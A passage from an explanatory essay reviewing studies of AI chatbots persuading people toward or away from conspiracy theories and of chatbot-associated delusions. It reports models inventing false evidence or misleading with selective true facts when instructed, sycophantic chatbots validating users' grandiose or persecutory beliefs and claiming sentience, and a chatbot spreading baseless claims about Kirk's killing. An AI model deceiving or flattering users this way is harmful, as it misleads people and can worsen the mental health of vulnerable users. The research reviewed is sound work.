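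Participants were persuaded even though they knew throughout that they were talking to an AI. Harari had said that the first regulation he would want is a requirement that AI disclose that it is an AI.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, including its safeguards, which made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief in it rose by 11.9 points.

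One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior", and put their confidence at 49. The chemtrail theory holds that the white trails behind aircraft contain secret chemicals. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it. The participant first remarked that it "looks like it affects more than behavior". By the end, they were writing that "we need to stand up to people in power", and their confidence had risen to 99.

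The researchers then told the participant, as they told everyone in the bunking group, that the chatbot had probably misled them. A new instance of GPT-4o read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim, explaining, for example, that the trails are ordinary contrails. The participant's final rating was 10.

Few people moved nearly that far, but the direction was typical. In Study 1 the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average and left people 5.8 points more skeptical than when they arrived. This is encouraging, but the conditions were about as favorable as they could be. The correction came within minutes, from a source with the full text of the deception, and after an admission that people had been deceived, and nobody gave QAnon's followers a correction like that.

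The researchers owed the participants a prompt correction, but it also means that nobody knows how long the induced beliefs would have lasted. DebunkBot's effect lasted two months, so these might have lasted too. But someone who leaves a conversation with a new false belief will probably hear friends or the news contradict it. QAnon's believers heard theirs contradicted constantly, but other believers explained the contradictions away. The participants had no such group, and none of them began as a committed believer or a firm skeptic.

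People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views and age did not reliably predict how easily people were persuaded. Belief in QAnon, by contrast, was associated with trust in far-right television in PRRI's surveys.

### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

Study 3 used the ordinary GPT-4o again but replaced the permission to invent evidence with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, a little over a third of its effect in Study 2.

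Part of the drop came from refusals. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the conspiracy theory, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model argued for the theory as instructed, it was only 64% as effective as it had been when allowed to lie.

It still had some effect because a chatbot can mislead with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Philosophers and psychologists call this "paltering". A fact-checker who checks each claim in such an argument may find nothing to correct. Pizzagate began in much the same way, with forum users reading coded messages into real emails.

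### Four newer models

In Study 4, the researchers replaced GPT-4o with models from four companies, kept each company's default safeguards, and again allowed the models to invent evidence. The results for bunking varied widely.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
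| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theory, so people assigned to be misled became more skeptical. The other three models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, but the comparison is rough because they also wrote about twice as much text per conversation and the participants were a separate sample. Claude had the largest average effect with far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, another sign that a persuasive case for a conspiracy theory doesn't have to consist mostly of lies.

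These are no longer the newest models, and the results are a poor guide to how their successors will behave. OpenAI's GPT-4o had complied almost every time, so a company's models can change a great deal from one generation to the next. A capable model can refuse this kind of request, as GPT-5.2 did, but the results for the other three show that capability alone doesn't make a model refuse.

### Believing without posting

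Study 4 also tested whether people would pass the conspiracy theory on. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it publicly. Costello and colleagues counted anyone who gave a rating above 50 as willing to post.

After debunking, the share of participants willing to post in favor of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After bunking, willingness to post in favor rose by only about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was clearly distinguishable from zero, although all three models had raised belief substantially.

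The researchers explain this by saying that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they think, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone whose confidence has risen from 50 to 70 still sees a fair chance that the theory is wrong, which may be enough to keep them quiet. Acting on a doubt raised by debunking takes less courage, since the easiest response is not to post. Debunking reduced willingness to share conspiracy posts even among people whose belief hadn't fallen.

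QAnon grew because people shared its claims. If chatbots persuaded many people who then said nothing, surveys would find more believers, but a new movement might not form.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants only reported what they would do, and no one posted anything. The averages are also little help in predicting what rare enthusiasts would do, and QAnon relied heavily on a few very active promoters and recruiters. People on an anonymous imageboard have hardly any reputation to lose. Software can also post by itself, as McGuffie and Newhouse feared, so it wouldn't need the people it persuades to spread anything.

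### Debunking while the news is fresh

QAnon thrived on breaking news such as Jeffrey Epstein's death, when believers and debunkers both have few facts. DebunkBot was first tested mostly on older theories that had long been rebutted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested debunking within days of two shootings: the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

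Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points among 472 people with conspiratorial views of the first shooting and by 7.5 points among 1,042 people with such views of the second. It also worked clearly better than a list of 15 checked facts. These effects are about half as large as those in 2024. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more often urged people to be patient and check their sources.

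In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Those mistakes barely affect the averages, but someone who believes in a cover-up could easily take one as evidence of it.

The researchers also tested whether skepticism about one event carried over to the next. After the second attempt on Trump's life, people who had gone through the debunking after the first had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth. The Kirk experiment did not replicate this effect. A month later, its participants were no less suspicious than the control group about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. A chatbot that corrects people after one event may therefore have to repeat almost all of that work after the next. Debunking also did not change support for political violence, which was already very low.

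### The chatbots people use

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, so the experiments show what a chatbot could do rather than what it usually does.

In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as a casually curious user in November 2024 and asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, including chemtrails, September 11 and the Kennedy assassination, but not QAnon. The chatbots usually described the theory and then countered it with facts. Perplexity did so most reliably. Google's Gemini often declined to answer political questions. The worst was the "Fun Mode" of xAI's Grok, which joked about whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election and answered a question about September 11 by recommending websites that promote the "inside job" theory.

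All seven chatbots did worst on the Kennedy assassination, where they tended to present conspiracy theories alongside the official account as if both were possible. Such answers may do harm even sixty years after the event because, as FitzGerald and colleagues point out, belief in one conspiracy theory makes people more likely to believe others. The researchers asked only single questions, so they could not see whether a chatbot would give in to a persistent user. They also tested models that are now old.

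More recent audits cover false news in general, and their results differ. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January. In August, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR wrote the 30 questions for that test with NewsGuard's researchers. The two audits used different claims, so the better result in August doesn't show that chatbots had improved since January.

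People who want a chatbot that agrees with them can also avoid the well-known ones. FitzGerald and colleagues mention the concern that conspiracy theorists will get around the safeguards and make their own chatbots. The technical obstacles are small, since three examples were enough to make GPT-3 answer like a QAnon believer. There is much less evidence on how many such chatbots exist, who uses them, or whether they persuade anyone.

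Conservative influencers were using a chatbot called Uncensored AI to spread disinformation, according to Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026). When one of them, Sulaiman Ahmed, asked who had killed Charlie Kirk, its answer was Israeli intelligence "or their proxies", a claim for which there is no evidence. Another, Matt Wallace, said it had found ties to a government program behind attempts on Trump's life. Euronews counted 3.4 million followers on X among Ahmed, Wallace and a third influencer who shared screenshots of the chatbot's answers. This is the nearest thing so far to Harari's machine-written scripture, although the influencers were using the answers as evidence for theories people had already made up.

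## Case reports and surveys of chatbot-associated delusions

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed false, fixed beliefs during heavy use of ordinary chatbots that nobody had instructed to mislead users. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis. "Chatbot-associated delusions" is a better name, because many reports describe delusions without the hallucinations or disorganized thinking that often come with psychosis.

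### How a chatbot can feed a delusion

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain such cases as a feedback loop. Folie à deux is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In their account, a chatbot takes the place of one of the two people.

The loop starts when a user mentions a suspicion or a grand idea. The model tends to agree, because companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that support what they already think. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. The reply often adds a reason or an implication in fluent, confident prose, and the user takes it as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. The user then returns with a stronger version of the idea. Since the model receives the whole conversation each time it generates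 a reply, its next answer builds on that stronger version.

A friend or colleague would probably object to a delusional idea at some point. Someone who talks mostly to a chatbot hears fewer objections, and ends up in what Dohnány and colleagues call an "echo chamber of one". QAnon's bakers, by contrast, had to convince one another of new ideas.

To test the loop, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a worker, paranoid to varying degrees, whose team had gone to lunch without them, and the other played a chatbot with one of six styles. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. This shows that the loop can occur, but the researchers had written paranoia into some of the roles, and a model playing a worried employee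 isn't evidence about how real employees think.

The part about training has better support. In the 2026 journal version, Dohnány and colleagues mention an experiment in which training chatbots to sound more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and agree with users' false beliefs.

### One patient's chat logs

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, published one of the first clinical case reports. They had the patient's chat logs, which most reports lack. "Ms. A" was a 26-year-old medical professional who took medication, including a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never had psychosis or mania, and she understood how language models work.

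She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours on call with little sleep. She used it partly for routine tasks and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night, giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". At first it warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

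Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and spent three more days in the hospital.

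Pierre and colleagues argue that the chatbot helped form the first delusion, which televisions and radios, the traditional subjects of such delusions, could not have done. The logs support this, since the chatbot supplied both material and reassurance while the belief was growing. But Ms. A brought the original idea herself, and she had several other risk factors, including what she called a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. The relapse also counts against the chatbot being the main cause, because sleep loss and stimulants preceded both episodes, while the second arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The first episode may still have made the second easier to trigger.

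In other patients the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after six weeks of treatment had helped him little.

### What news reports can show

*AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* (Sim) describes a review of 20 media reports of chatbot-associated delusions, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026 by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London. Morrin used media reports because no clinical cases had been published when he began. He sorted the delusions into grandiose, romantic and paranoid. Grandiose delusions were the most common, and some chatbots had suggested that cosmic beings were speaking to the user through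 them. Morrin concluded that chatbots can encourage delusions, but he found no evidence that they cause hallucinations or disordered thought, and he confirmed cases only in people who were already vulnerable.

Twenty news stories can't show how often chatbot-associated delusions occur. Reporters choose striking cases, and nobody counts the users who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The stories are also weak evidence of cause. About 3% of people experience psychosis at some point in their lives, so roughly 27 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be expected to do so even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them will fall ill during a period of heavy use.

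John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he points out that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, and that staying up all night with a chatbot can harm anyone's mental health. He prefers to ask whether the chatbot in each case triggered psychosis in someone with no history of it, worsened an existing illness, helped develop a delusion into a plan, or was simply the subject of the delusion. He thinks the first is very rare.

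*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of a larger set of cases. Clinicians read 185 reports that users, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 57% of the delusional cases and persecutory ones in 34%. QAnon's central story is about a persecuting cabal, but these delusions were more often about the user's own importance, which would be expected if the chatbots' flattery contributed to them.

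Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. The timing is consistent with the feedback loop, but chatbot use was also growing, and press coverage may have prompted people to come forward. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, so the 185 cases, like the 20, can't show how common such harm is.

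### A thousand people, one belief or many

In his blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares these cases with QAnon. He notes that nobody diagnosed QAnon's followers with "social media psychosis", partly because psychiatrists exempt widely held beliefs. Someone who thinks that demons are attacking them is delusional, unless they come from a culture where many people think so. By this rule, if social media leads a thousand people to the same strange belief, they are not psychotic, but if chatbots lead a thousand people to a different strange belief each, they may be. Alexander asks whether this is "a meaningful difference, or an accounting convention".

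There is a good case for distinguishing beliefs shared by a group from beliefs a person holds alone. As Alexander argues, most people believe what their friends believe rather than working out their beliefs from a detailed model of the world. An odd idea can therefore take hold in a group of healthy people, and holding it reveals little about any one member's mind. Someone who arrives alone at a belief that everyone around them rejects is more likely to be ill. Shared beliefs are also easier to live with. In PRRI's survey, QAnon believers named almost as many close confidants as people who rejected its claims did, while more than half of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied mentioned social isolation.

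The case for a convention starts with Alexander's follow-up question about what to say if the thousand believers are "you and your 999 ChatGPT instances". If people take their beliefs from the company they keep, someone whose main company is a chatbot may pick up a delusion in the same ordinary way that a Facebook user picked up QAnon. In folie à deux, separating the second person from the first usually cures the second, which suggests that their belief came from the company they kept and not from an illness of their own. The exemption also partly protects psychiatrists from calling somebody's religion a disease. The standard American diagnostic manual describes delusions as fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not change, which fits many of Q's followers quite well. Not all of them were healthy, as the mental health concerns among QAnon offenders show.

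The convention looks weakest at explaining how people come to believe something and is more useful for predicting what happens next. A doctor can treat Ms. A and ask her to stop using the chatbot, but can't do much about a belief that millions of people share. A thousand people with unrelated delusions, however, have no reason to gather in one place.

### Counting cases

Alexander also made one of the first estimates of how common the problem is. He asked his blog's readers to take a survey without telling them the subject, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond. His main question was whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases.

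He assumed that each respondent had about 50 family members and co-workers, bringing the total to 150 contacts per respondent. The 4,156 respondents would then have 623,400 contacts, and 77 cases among them is about 1 in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for roughly a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit the term at least loosely.

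| What the respondent reported | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and now had odd ideas but was mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now seemed fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, fits the frightening account. Counting only those cases, Alexander estimates the rate at 1 in 100,000 people a year.

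He checked the method by asking how many of the respondents' contacts had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%, which suggests that 150 contacts per respondent is about right. But respondents may not know that a friend spent a month believing ChatGPT was a god, and hidden cases like this would make the estimate too low. Respondents could also make it too high by labeling people psychotic when their talk about AI was only annoying.

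The strict estimate is less certain because it rests on only six people. Chance alone could have halved or doubled it, and "no known risk factor" only means that the respondent didn't mention one. Readers of a blog that often covers AI are also unusual, though Alexander thinks their greater use of chatbots and their better understanding of them roughly cancel out. He offers the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is a reasonable way to use it. Applied to American adults, the loose rate would mean about 26,000 cases a year. That is a tiny fraction of PRRI's count of QAnon believers, although agreeing with a pollster is a much weaker criterion than having a breakdown that friends notice.

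### Company figures and chat logs

OpenAI's own figure looks much higher. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, or about 1 in 1,400, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people.

This doesn't contradict Alexander, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness whether or not a chatbot had contributed. The estimate is also very sensitive to error. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Even if nobody were ill, a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1%, which is above the published figure.

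*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis led by researchers at Anthropic, used software to sort 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some, Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and some users had apparently acted on conspiracy theories that it had validated. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. Companies that train on such ratings risk rewarding the behavior that starts the feedback loop.

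*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at the loop in real conversations. It used an LLM to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. It was 3.9 times as likely to do this in the few messages after a user expressed romantic interest. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after such claims, though it's unclear whether the claims kept users talking or came up because users were already absorbed.

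These numbers show that the affirming half of the loop occurs in practice, but not that it caused the delusions, because Moore and colleagues had no logs from comparable users who stayed well. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the messages that could be traced to a model, may have flattered all users at a similar rate. The study also isn't fully independent of Morrin's 185 reports, because the Human Line Project supplied some of its logs.

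As of August 2026, there was no proper epidemiological study. *Playing with the dials of belief* calls the cases "presumably infrequent" and describes this judgment as provisional for that reason. Existing figures consistently show that severe cases affect a small fraction of users, but they can't show how many of those people would have become ill anyway.

### Spiralism

Some people who believe their chatbot has awakened have found one another online, in a loose scene known as "spiralism". They swap prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, and post mystical chatbot-written texts in which spirals recur. These texts are another candidate for the machine-written scripture that Harari predicted.

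Nobody has a reliable estimate of the scene's size. Most descriptions are based on posts, which don't show who is sincere, who is role-playing, or how many accounts one person runs. Many participants may not be clinically ill. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, notes that some users report "spiritual awakening" experiences that doctors don't recognize as mental illness but that can still be destabilizing.

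In the chat logs, two users' private beliefs took forms that they could share. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into many conversations and revised it along the way. Anyone could copy such a message into their own chatbot. The chatbot told the user that they had "built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Another user wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions and tried to found a church, though Moore and colleagues describe the church only as an attempt.

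The beliefs are also more alike than Alexander's thousand different ones. Nearly half of the delusional cases that Morrin and colleagues studied involved a belief that an AI was conscious, and all 19 users in the logs treated their chatbot as a person. These people could arrive at the same idea without meeting because most of them were using the same product. That could make recruitment easy, since a newcomer to a spiralist forum may already have had the experience its members describe.

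They may have a common enemy. Many of the 19 feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and one came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide. Such a grievance could unite people in a way that a private revelation about physics could not. But QAnon also had Q to follow, dates to wait for, and promoters. The evidence on spiralism shows people exchanging texts and experiences but not acting as a group, and each believer's strongest tie may be to their own chatbot. The Human Line Project, the online community that supplied much of the evidence on these delusions, consists of people who have concluded that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them.
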